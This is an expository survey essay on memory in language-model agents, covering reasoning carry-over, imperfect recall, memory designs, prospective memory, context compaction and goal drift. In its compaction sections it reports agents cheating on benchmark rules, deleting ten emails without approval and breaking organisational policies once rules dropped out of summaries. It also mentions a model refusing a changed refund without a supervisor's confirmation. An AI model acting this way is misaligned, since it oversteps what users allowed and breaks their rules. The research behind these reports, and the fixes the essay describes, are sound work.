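Baldelli and colleagues state that chat interfaces discard the model's reasoning after each turn. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* confirms this for o3 and o4-mini. Newer interfaces for developers can keep it. OpenAI makes the reasoning from all earlier turns available to GPT-5.6 by default, while its earlier models default to reasoning from the current turn only. For the reasoning to carry over, the developer has to continue from the previous response or send the stored reasoning back. OpenAI lists the same feature for the GPT-6 family.

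According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on and all the newest models keep reasoning from earlier turns by default. Sonnet 4.5, which Baldelli and colleagues tested, keeps only the reasoning for the current turn. A model that receives its old reasoning is no longer a public-only agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The missing memory in Hangman was therefore a limit of the interface, and the companies have since changed the default.

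Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model wrote its choice there. Claude can skip reasoning on simple requests, and GPT-5.1 produced none in the Hangman demonstration. Stored reasoning can also be lost, as when switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 mid-conversation drops the reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes another case. If the developer's software has changed an earlier message, the interface returns an error unless the developer agrees to drop the affected reasoning. This check applies to all accounts on some recent models and only to new accounts on others. Anthropic introduced it to make it harder for others to extract the reasoning and train their own models on it.

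Anthropic also encrypts the stored reasoning and shows developers at most a summary, so the shop could not reliably check what voucher limit its agent had chosen. A note in the shop's own harness is readable, survives a change of model, and need not contain anything except the limit.

### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists studied agents that forget long before language models existed. A decision problem has imperfect recall if the decision maker forgets something they knew earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) illustrate this in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* with an absent-minded driver planning his trip home from a bar.

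A driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1.

He does better by choosing at random at each exit. If he continues with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

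4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest when 4 − 6p = 0, which gives p = 2/3 and a payoff of 4/3. Tossing a coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The driver has to make a new random choice at each exit, because if he tossed one coin in the bar to decide between always exiting and always continuing, he could never get home.

The shop's agent would be in the same position if the harness called it on Wednesday and Thursday with identical input, and the right policy was to wait on the first call and close the case on the second. With greedy decoding, it would do the same thing both times. Random token choice would sometimes produce the right sequence, so removing the randomness here would make the agent worse.

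Memory is a much better repair. A driver who knows whether he has passed an exit continues at the first, leaves at the second and earns 4. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external memory aids by assumption, but an engineer can record in the input that one exit has gone by. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) measures the value of memory as the ratio of the payoff with it to the payoff without it, which here is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3.

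Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the driver's best plan seems wrong to him once he is on the road. Under that plan he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so over many trips 60% of his arrivals at an exit are at the first. Suppose he stops at an exit and picks a new p for this exit and any later one. His expected payoff is now

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

The best p is now 1/3, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect when he made the plan. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns just 32/27, or about 1.19.

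Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but that there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein's paper also describes a way to avoid the conflict. The driver can treat his choice as affecting only the exit in front of him and assume that he will follow the original plan at the other one. Exiting and continuing then both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to change the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning appealing and neither valid in every case, but they hold that committing to the original plan is the right rule. For an engineer who can't add memory, this suggests fixing one probability in advance for all the identical calls. A model that estimated its position at each call could end up with the worse plan.

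### Making two calls agree

The Hangman host has a milder problem than the driver. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) calls an agent absent-minded if it can't remember whether it has already made a decision, and forgetful if it can't remember what it decided. The host can see from the transcript that it has already chosen a word, so it is only forgetful.

This difference affects whether randomness is useful. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, building on earlier work by Isbell, that a decision maker who acts alone and is never absent-minded can always do at least as well with a fixed plan, such as always playing "apple", as with a random one. In Hangman, a second player is trying to guess the word, so the host needs a less predictable choice and then has to remember the result of its own random draw.

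Suppose the shop gives a €5 voucher to a random half of the customers who receive damaged goods, to see whether they come back. Monday's call decides whether the kettle's owner gets one, and Friday's call has to honour the decision. If each call makes its own fair random choice and nothing passes between them, they agree with probability

½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

More generally, if two separate calls each choose the voucher with probability p, they make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Raising p to 0.9 makes them agree 82% of the time, but then nearly everyone gets a voucher.

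If Monday's call saves its decision in a note and Friday's call follows the note, the two always agree, and half of the customers still get a voucher. A shared random number has the same effect. The harness draws a number u between 0 and 1 when the case opens, keeps it private and uses it in both calls. The customer gets a voucher if u is below 0.5. Neither call needs the other's output, so this also works for two copies of the agent handling the same customer's chat and email at the same time.

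Giving both calls the same decoder seed is less reliable, because Friday's input is longer than Monday's. It is safer to have ordinary code compare u with 0.5 and pass the result to the model. The shop could also give vouchers to customers with even order numbers, which requires no stored note or random draw, but customers might discover the rule.

The voucher calls are like colleagues who can't talk to each other. Piccione and Rubinstein mention Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which a forgetful decision maker stands for an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) applies this to teams of AI agents with limited communication. The later colleague can learn what the earlier one did from a note, or the two can coordinate in advance with a shared random number.

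Designers sometimes make agents forget on purpose. Poker programs discard unimportant details of past play to keep the game small enough to solve. Developers may also want to test an agent in a simulation that it can't tell apart from real use, which puts it in much the same position as the driver. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 test problems, including such simulations and systems that request sensitive information. On these problems, regret matching, a method that shifts a strategy towards the actions that would have produced better results, consistently outperformed the usual optimization methods, often by orders of magnitude.

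More memory never hurts an ideal decision maker who acts alone, because it can ignore what it remembers. But other people may behave differently because it remembers, and *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* gives an example in which both players do worse when one of them gains perfect recall. A customer might not tell the shop's agent the smallest refund she would accept unless she knew the agent would forget it before making an offer.

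## Carrying memory from one episode to the next

Forgetting is a problem for most of a shop's business. Suppose the shop's agent promises on Monday to refund the kettle's owner €64 on Friday. On Wednesday she decides to keep the cracked kettle and accepts €40 instead. The harness closes each conversation overnight, so Friday's payment depends on what the harness saved.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reset after every task as stateless "by construction". They are easier to check because a designer only has to look at the current input and tool calls. If an agent keeps records between tasks, an entry from months ago can determine what it does today. The 435 works surveyed in the paper focus more on storing and retrieving such records than on correcting or removing them.

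For Monday's promise to control Friday's payment, the agent has to write it down, keep it intact and retrieve it on Friday. The model then has to recognise that the promise applies and reconcile it with Wednesday's change. Finally, the agent has to act on it. If recognising and reconciling count as one stage, there are five. Suppose each succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. The promise then governs the payment with probability

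0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

This calculation doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because each rate applies only to cases that reached that stage. Making one stage perfect raises the total to 81%, and raising all five to 99% brings it to 95%. But if the agent acts on only 55% of the promises that reach the last stage, the total falls to 45%. The customer may get the right amount more often than that, since an agent that has forgotten its promise can still pay her for another reason.

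### What each kind of memory keeps

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, separate what an agent has stored from what the model receives:

mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | I, oₜ, mₜ)

M is the whole store, oₜ is the new observation (such as Friday's message), and mₜ is the part of the store that the harness retrieves for this decision. The model then produces an action aₜ from its standing instructions I, the observation and mₜ. Memory designs differ in what they put into M and how they select mₜ.

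The simplest design keeps every transcript and puts them all into the input. This preserves everything, including the order of events, so the model can see that €40 came after €64. But the input grows with every episode, and irrelevant material can mislead the model. *MemCtrl* (2026) describes a simulated household agent that had to move all the plates to one corner. With its complete history in the input, it went to the refrigerator instead. *AgenticSTS* (2026) adds that a full log makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single memory.

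A second design keeps a short note that the model rewrites after each episode, much as a harness may summarise a long run. On Wednesday, the model changes "refund €64 on Friday" to "refund €40 on Friday". The note stays short and current, but it loses the history of the case, and each rewrite may drop other details. If a detail has a 99% chance of surviving each nightly rewrite, it has a 74% chance of surviving thirty nights. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact date or order number a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall.

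Retrieval by similarity keeps the original wording. The harness splits the history into passages, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the passages closest in meaning to the new message. This works even when the history is far too long to fit in the model's input. However, Monday's and Wednesday's passages both resemble "where is my refund?", and similarity doesn't show which is current.

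A passage can also lose the context that shows when it applies, which *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls context collapse. The RaMem system stores the time, participants and session with each memory and favours memories that match the period in the question. It was tested on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. With GPT-4o, its mean score for overlap with the correct answer was 46.5 across the four types of question, compared with 39.1 for the best rival. The published average for RaMem is higher, at 51.66, but it isn't the plain mean of the four scores. The rivals' averages are plain means, so the published gap of 12.6 points is too large.

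Structured records put each fact into fields. *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system in which each record contains a self-contained statement, its type, the people and things involved, the topic, the period it covers and a link to the original dialogue. The model resolves pronouns and relative dates when it writes the record, so "I'll refund it on Friday" might become "The shop will refund €64 for order A173 on 9 October". Li and colleagues report 89.22% accuracy on LoCoMo and 92.20% on LongMemEval-S, a similar benchmark. The system processes a whole stretch of conversation at once, and on LoCoMo it used 86% fewer tokens to build its memory than A-Mem, an earlier system. Anything the model fails to extract is missing from the record, though the link may help recover it.

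A model can also learn to manage its memory through reinforcement learning. *Agentic Memory* (2026) trained a model on questions that require facts from several documents, then tested it on those and on four other kinds of task, including simulated household chores. In *MemCtrl*, a small trained filter selects which observations to keep. It raised a Qwen model's average score on a household benchmark from 14.3% to about 22%, while GPT-4o scored 59% without the filter. A filter trained on expert choices did about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning, so the gain seems to come from filtering rather than from the training method. A learned filter also keeps only what its training rewarded, so if no training task depended on a promise made days earlier, the filter was not trained to retain one.

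### Agents with and without memory

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) compared several of these designs over 23,440 episodes of simulated customer support, IT work and personal assistance. Some of its support tasks closely resemble the kettle case. In one episode, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer tells the agent not to pay yet. In the hardest tasks, a later episode changes the amount. In the final episode, the agent must pay the refund but isn't told the amount, and an automatic check confirms that it can find the figure only in its memory. The tools, the decoder settings (temperature zero) and the rest of the prompt stay the same, so only the block of remembered text differs between conditions.

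A check confirmed that, without memory, GPT-4.1-mini completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier episode. On the simplest of these tasks, every memory design raised the success rate by 55 to 100 percentage points. The designs differed more when a fact had changed. A full log gave a success rate of 1.00 with all three models. The table shows the other designs' rates for customer support, IT work and personal assistance, in that order.

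| Memory design | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by similarity | 0.90 / 0.95 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.38 / 0.37 |
| Summary rewritten each episode | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.80 / 1.00 |
| Fact records that overwrite old values | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.90 |

The summary and the fact records replace the old amount when they store the new one. Retrieval often returns both, so the model has to choose between them. In an earlier part of the study, adding retrieval to the fact records made them less reliable in all three areas, because it brought back the old values. A check on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, found the same pattern in customer support, where retrieval scored 0.75 and the summary and the fact records both scored 1.00.

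Retrieval was also the least predictable design. With GPT-4.1-mini, three seeds gave success rates of 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75 on the same type of support task. Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, about half of which depended on memory, so some of the spread is probably chance.

A design's performance depends heavily on the software that writes the records. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written extraction rules with a language model, success on IT tasks that combined several facts fell from 1.00 to 0.40. A full log avoids this problem, but on the simplest support tasks it cost 2.7 times as much per episode as having no memory, even with histories only a few episodes long.

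The tasks are synthetic, with scripted users, and they favour overwriting because the latest value is always the right one. If Wednesday's message had come from someone pretending to be the customer, a system that overwrites would have erased the correct amount. A shop could avoid this by keeping both entries and marking the old one as replaced.

### Remembering a fact and acting on it

An agent can have the right fact in its input and still not use it. On the tasks with changed facts, retrieval gave GPT-4.1-mini the correct new value in 55 episodes, and the model acted on it in 30 of them. The second number may be slightly higher, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent wrote in a different format.

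Commercial assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, already offer memory across conversations. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, directly measured the gap between remembering information about a user and acting on it. They tested 16 set-ups, in which some models received the whole history and others used separate memory systems. The histories belonged to 50 invented users and contained 1,000 preferences and personal facts, such as a pollen allergy.

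Each fact had two tests, in separate sessions. In the Know test, the user asks directly, for example, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the Act test, she makes a request that the fact should influence, such as asking for a place to have a spring picnic, without mentioning the allergy. A judge model compares the reply with one from the same model without memory, and passes it if it takes the fact into account in a way the other doesn't. The main measure is

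utilization rate = facts that pass both tests / facts that pass the Know test

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, acting on about two thirds of the facts it remembered. It recalled 99.3% of the facts users had stated outright, but only 49.0% of those they had mentioned in passing, for instance in an email they wanted help with. GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16.3% of the facts it remembered when it received the whole history. Mem0, one of the retrieval systems from the Hangman study, raised this to 54.6%. Rates were lowest for health-related facts, where ignoring one can do the most harm.

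The Act test is strict. If the model without memory already suggests an indoor picnic, the model that remembers the allergy gets no credit for suggesting the same thing, so the real rates may be somewhat higher. But each fact appeared in only one passage, with little to contradict it, and Feng and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in real conversations.

They also examined why Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test in 722 cases. They first added the original conversation to the Act test's input. If the model then passed, the cause was retrieval. If it still failed, they added a plain statement of the fact, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". A pass at this point meant that the cause was comprehension, because the model hadn't worked the fact out from the conversation. Another failure meant that the cause was application, because the model had been given the fact and didn't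 apply it. Retrieval accounted for 30.7% of the cases, comprehension for 53.0% and application for 16.2%.

A promised refund is more like the facts that users stated outright, and for those, retrieval was the most common cause of failure, at 48.7%. This is probably because a request for a picnic spot doesn't resemble the stored passage about allergies the way a question about allergies does. Similarly, the shop's agent could correctly answer "What did you promise me?" but fail to retrieve the promise when it processes Friday's payments.

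### Acting on the right day

To keep a promise, an agent must recall it at the right time, even if the promise is stored perfectly. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) divides it into forming an intention, retaining it, starting to act on it and carrying it out.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people go through an imaginary week. At each of 80 steps, an agent must choose an everyday activity and decide whether any earlier intention is due, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear only if the agent checks the clock or another source of information. Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups.

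Seven of the tasks depended on an instruction from an earlier day. Across eight models, agents with no special help carried out 44.6% of these on time (25 of 56), and agents that kept a to-do list carried out 37.5% (21 of 56). The gap is too small to show that the list did harm, but the list evidently didn't solve the problem. The best set-up, which let the agent turn on regular reminders to check for changes, reached 50%.

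Tasks that somebody had later changed, as in the kettle case, were about as hard. The best result on these was 47.2%, from automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes. The reminders also increased the number of actions the agents took that weren't due, from 199 without help to 489. The paper's abstract lists GPT-5.4 as having the best overall score, 65.1%, but that figure is the average of all eight models in the best set-up, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%.

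If the promise is in a record with a due date, an ordinary scheduler can start the agent on Friday morning with that record in its input, so the shop doesn't need the model to keep track of the date. The same method works for events that software can detect, such as a courier marking a parcel as delivered. It works less well for a promise to offer a discount "next time she seems unhappy", because something has to read every message and judge her mood.

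### How memory creates new contradictions

Memory makes it possible for an agent to act on out-of-date information from earlier episodes, sometimes even when it knows the information is out of date. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with an old memory. Models could recognise that a memory was outdated without applying the new information, and questions that assumed the old information was still true often misled them. For example, if the kettle's owner asks on Friday, "Will my €64 arrive today?", the agent may say yes. Checking new information against stored memories before saving it improved the results substantially.

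Some entries become wrong when a fact they don't mention changes. Suppose the agent also noted on Monday that a courier should collect the kettle for return. Changing the refund from €64 to €40 doesn't update that note, so on Friday a courier arrives for a kettle the customer is keeping. *PACMI* (2026) tests chains of this kind, in which one memory supports a second and a third uses the second. Its method records how entries depend on one another, so that a change to one can trigger a check of the rest. The shop could do this by linking the collection note to the full refund.

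Memory can also carry errors forward. If the agent misreads €64 as €46 and saves it, Thursday's summary may repeat the figure, and a later note may give it as the usual price of a kettle. The three entries would then agree, but only because they all come from one mistake. A link from each entry to its source would show this shared origin. Luo and colleagues cite research in which letting memory grow without limit made agents perform worse, because errors spread through it.

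Whether the agent should obey an entry also depends on where the entry came from. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 a full log, it completed only 75% of the support tasks with changed refunds, although the older and smaller models had completed all of them. In the transcripts, it quoted the new amount correctly but refused to pay without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating the user's claim. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably the right behaviour, though they tested it on only 50 episodes. The shop's records should therefore include who agreed to each change, since a note that says "manager approved" is dangerous if the only source was the customer.

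Copies of the same model can also start to contradict each other. Suppose the shop runs one copy of its agent for chat and another for email, each with its own notes. The chat copy agreed to €40 on Wednesday. If the customer emails on Friday, the email copy may offer her €64 or have no record of a refund, even though both copies have identical weights and instructions. Mishra and Mishra's comparison shows that remembered text alone can make this much difference. But it compared memory designs rather than copies with separate histories, so it doesn't show how quickly copies diverge in practice.

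Small differences can build up. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per case of saving a mistaken general rule, such as "we never refund kettles". After each has handled 100 cases, the chance that neither has saved one is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A shared store would keep the copies consistent with each other, but it would also pass each copy's mistakes to the other. The shop could limit this by letting the copies share facts about individual orders and requiring a person to approve any general rule.

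### Whether an agent with memory is still stateless

Perrier and Bennett call the model inside an agent stateless because it receives only the current input. One might conclude that an agent with external memory is stateless too. That confuses the model call with the system that contains it. The difference is easy to see if we write them as separate functions:

model call: p(y | x)

whole system: (aₜ, Mₜ₊₁) = F(oₜ, Mₜ)

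A call to the language model takes an input x, returns a reply y and stores nothing. At each step, the whole system receives an observation oₜ, takes an action aₜ and passes an updated memory store Mₜ₊₁ to the next step. Similarly, a circuit that adds two numbers stores nothing, but a machine that saves each result and feeds it back into the circuit can count.

A simple test for state is to send a system the same request after different histories and see whether its response depends on them. An agent that pays €40 after Wednesday's agreement and €64 without it has state, even though its weights have not changed. The kettle's owner deals with the whole system, so for her the agent is not stateless.

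Everything a decision requires has to be in the model's input at the same time, and Perrier and Bennett propose two scores that measure whether it is. They divide each run into short windows of consecutive steps. The weak persistence score is the share of windows in which every required item appears at some step. The strong score is the share in which at least one step contains all the items.

Suppose Friday's run has five steps and forms a single window. To pay correctly, the agent needs the promise, the new amount and a record showing that nobody has paid yet. Each item is in the input 90% of the time, independently of the others and of earlier steps. The probabilities are then:

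- each item appears at some step: (1 − 0.1⁵)³ ≈ 99.997%
- all three appear together at some step: 1 − (1 − 0.9³)⁵ ≈ 99.9%
- all three appear together at the step when the agent pays: 0.9³ ≈ 73%

Even the strong score would miss this problem, because it accepts any step in the window. A tester should therefore use a window that contains only the payment step, where the two scores are the same. The tester also needs to define carefully when an item counts as active. Perrier and Bennett's formal definition lets an item count as active if it is in the memory store, although their own example treats an unretrieved memory as inactive. For the shop, the promise should count as active only when it is in the model's input.

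An agent can fail even when its input contains every fact it needs. In one set of Mishra and Mishra's support tasks, the agent had to combine several facts, and it succeeded only 60% of the time with a full log that contained all of them. Before the payment step, the harness can look up every open promise for order A173 by its order number instead of relying on similarity. The refund tool can then reject any amount that differs from the record. Both measures require the shop to know in advance which facts a payment needs. A programming agent changing a large project often can't know which of its earlier decisions matter, and the full history may be too long to include.

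## Finite context windows, summaries and goal drift

Suppose the shop asks a programming agent to rebuild its returns page and says in the first message not to touch the payments code. Hours later, the agent edits that code. The instruction may have dropped out of the model's input because the context window was full. It may still have been in the input, among 150,000 tokens of test output, but had no effect. Or the agent may have edited so many files in a row that the model continued the pattern. The damage is the same in each case, but a larger context window would help only in the first.

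### Text that fits but has little effect

By March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had models with context windows of about a million tokens, but a model can accept that much text and still use it badly. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compiles scores on MRCR v2, a test in which the model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. All three companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

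Models start to become less reliable well before their input reaches a million tokens. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that the performance of 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. An agent can therefore get worse during a run even if nothing has dropped out of its input.

This can happen even in a short conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions from existing tests into fragments, which a simulated user revealed at most one per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get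 three.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, the average score was 39% lower when the model received the instruction in fragments over several turns than when it received the whole instruction at once. Putting the same fragments into one message as a bulleted list preserved 95.1% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Only one of the six kinds of task involved long texts, so full context windows don't explain it either.

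Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. When they split the instruction, the 90th percentile fell by 16% and the gap between the percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller test with two models, a gap of about 30 points remained even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user. They found that models tend to propose a complete answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on that answer. Recorded errors lead to further errors in long runs in a similar way.

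The obvious fix is to restate what the user has asked for. Laban and colleagues tried this on four of the tasks with two older models. The table gives average scores.

| How the model receives the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All fragments, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fragment per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Same, with all fragments restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
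| Same, with earlier fragments restated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered only about half of the loss. The newest message then contained every fragment, as in the second row, but the conversation also included the model's own earlier answers. Those answers evidently did harm, which is a reason to start a new conversation instead of adding a reminder to the old one. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team recommends having the model summarise all the requests, then opening a new chat with the summary.

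In a retest reported in the same article, models from GPT-5 onward lost 33% on average, slightly less than the earlier 39%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, ran 414 of the tasks on eight models, from the small Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% with one message and 55.4% with several. If the user also proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy fell to 47.4%, although the task was the same. A shop's agent faces this problem when a customer writes "store credit would do, actually no, I want the refund".

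The average combines very different results across tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Some of the database drop may come from a flaw in the test, since five of the eight models scored either 42.1% or 43.0% on it despite having very different abilities. The conversations may leave something out, or the scoring may reject reasonable answers.

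Training can remove much of the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using each model's own answer to the full request as the target for its answer at the end of a conversation. This closed 75–100% of the gap between the two on school mathematics. For these tasks, then, the problem came from what the models had learned rather than the size of the context window.

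### When the window fills

Suppose each step of the programming job adds 2,000 tokens of code, test results and reasoning. A 200,000-token window is full after 100 steps. The harness can then discard the oldest text to make room, which engineers call truncation. Unless the harness protects the first message, it will discard the instruction about the payments code first.

Compaction replaces the history with a summary, usually written by the same model. If the summary takes 5,000 tokens, it compresses the history 40 to 1 and leaves room for another 97 steps. The next summary covers both the first summary and everything since. By the tenth compaction, around step 977, one 5,000-token summary replaces about 1.95 million tokens of history, a ratio of 390 to 1. Any information that remains from the first hundred steps has been summarized ten times.

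The model may not be able to tell that its history has been compacted. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) describes asking an agent whether it had been through compaction, just after the software had compacted its history. The agent said it had not, although it could describe the summary in its window, which it explained as a briefing from the start of the conversation. When Waites added a line to the input giving the number of compactions, the agent answered correctly. This is a single anecdote, but the fix adds only one line to the input, and the model can infer from it that its account of earlier events may be incomplete.

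Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how compaction affects performance on long tasks, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a command-line program from its behaviour. They used one harness and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the threshold had no measurable effect on the score. For GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, the score on reproducing papers was 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

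None of the alternatives tested did better than an ordinary summary, and some did worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's hardly changed. Two runs per task and setting may be too few to detect smaller differences.

These results are less reassuring than they look because the agents' goal never changed and they could reread their code and notes from files after each compaction. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" for this reason. An agent has no such files when a user keeps changing a request in conversation.

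### Instructions lost in the summary

The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had another model check each summary for these rules. Nothing restores a rule to the next summary once it is missing from one. The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

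The averages combine models that differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked an average of 0.51 rules per compaction, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models also compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so some of the rise over a run may come from the mix of models.

In these runs, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so rules missing from the summaries do not explain when the cheating started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even lead agents to omit rules, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

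Other experiments show more directly that losing a rule changes behaviour. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeys at first. After compaction, the user asks it to continue, and it deletes ten emails without approval.

In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents broke a rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived compaction and in 38% of the 315 cases where it didn't. These counts include deliberate attempts to sabotage the compaction, so they don't show how often rules disappear in ordinary use. Shortening the summary from 300 words to 15 cut the rules' survival rate from 88% to 23%. Compaction raised violations of an organisation's own policies by 50 percentage points, but it raised violations of safety norms by only 6 points. The model had learned those norms in training, so they don't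 depend on the summary.

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from 44 recorded sessions between people and a coding agent, which Salle and colleagues also examined. Users had given 269 instructions before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, such as "Don't touch the payments code." Salle and colleagues suspect that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and loses many rules because it can continue without them, though not correctly.

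Salle and colleagues report that *Lost in Context Compaction* found a much lower survival rate, about 17%. The paper tested mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows, and only rules about how to proceed, which were also among the instructions least likely to survive in the recorded sessions. Survival rates will vary with the model and the kind of instruction.

### Keeping the goal out of the summary

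The simplest fix is to put the rules where they won't be summarised. In Salle and colleagues' harness, the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, stayed the same after every compaction. The three rules against cheating were in the first user message, so whether they were kept depended on the summary. Moving them to the system prompt would have preserved their text.

Waites describes a more general version, called pinning. The user or the agent marks a passage, and the harness copies it word for word into every new context. In *Governance Decay*, pinning the rule brought violations back to zero.

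Pinning requires identifying which text needs it. This is easy for a rule in the original assignment and harder for one that a user mentions in passing at step 340. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a separate extractor that looks for such instructions and stores them apart from the summary. The extractor can also miss an instruction or keep one that the user has since withdrawn, so outdated entries need the same care here as in storage between episodes.

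A programming agent can also keep a plan on disk, listing finished and unfinished work, and read it after each compaction. The file preserves details that would take up too much of the window, but it affects the next action only if the agent opens it. Salle and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the harness saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. This brought no clear gain, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The harness can avoid the risk that the agent never opens the file by inserting a short plan into the context automatically.

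Delegation keeps the text from entering the main window. If the agent needs to know how the old returns page calculated postage, it can start a second agent with an empty context, which reads 150,000 tokens of old code and returns a 1,000-token report. Only the report is added to the main agent's history. But information can now get lost in two places. If the assignment leaves out the rule about the payments code, the second agent won't know it, and if the report leaves out a special case, the main agent can't take it into account. Salle and colleagues cite earlier work in which delegating subtasks like this did better than summaries on question answering and web search, but they leave a comparison on long agent tasks to future research.

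### When the goal is still in the input

If lost text caused most breakdowns, they should begin around the time the context window fills. In Vending-Bench, a test by Backlund and Petersson (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited Goal Drift* that even capable models can fail catastrophically on this test, and that a run can exceed 20 million tokens. That much text would fill a 200,000-token window a hundred times. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the breakdowns and when the window filled. This is evidence against lost text as the main cause, but it doesn't rule it out, because forgetting an order may not cause trouble until the delivery arrives.

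Experiments in which the goal stayed in the input throughout give cleaner evidence. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied goal drift with an agent that manages the investments of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which represents a quarter of a year, the agent receives new stock prices and can buy and sell. The two goals call for different stocks, so a program can measure drift from the trades.

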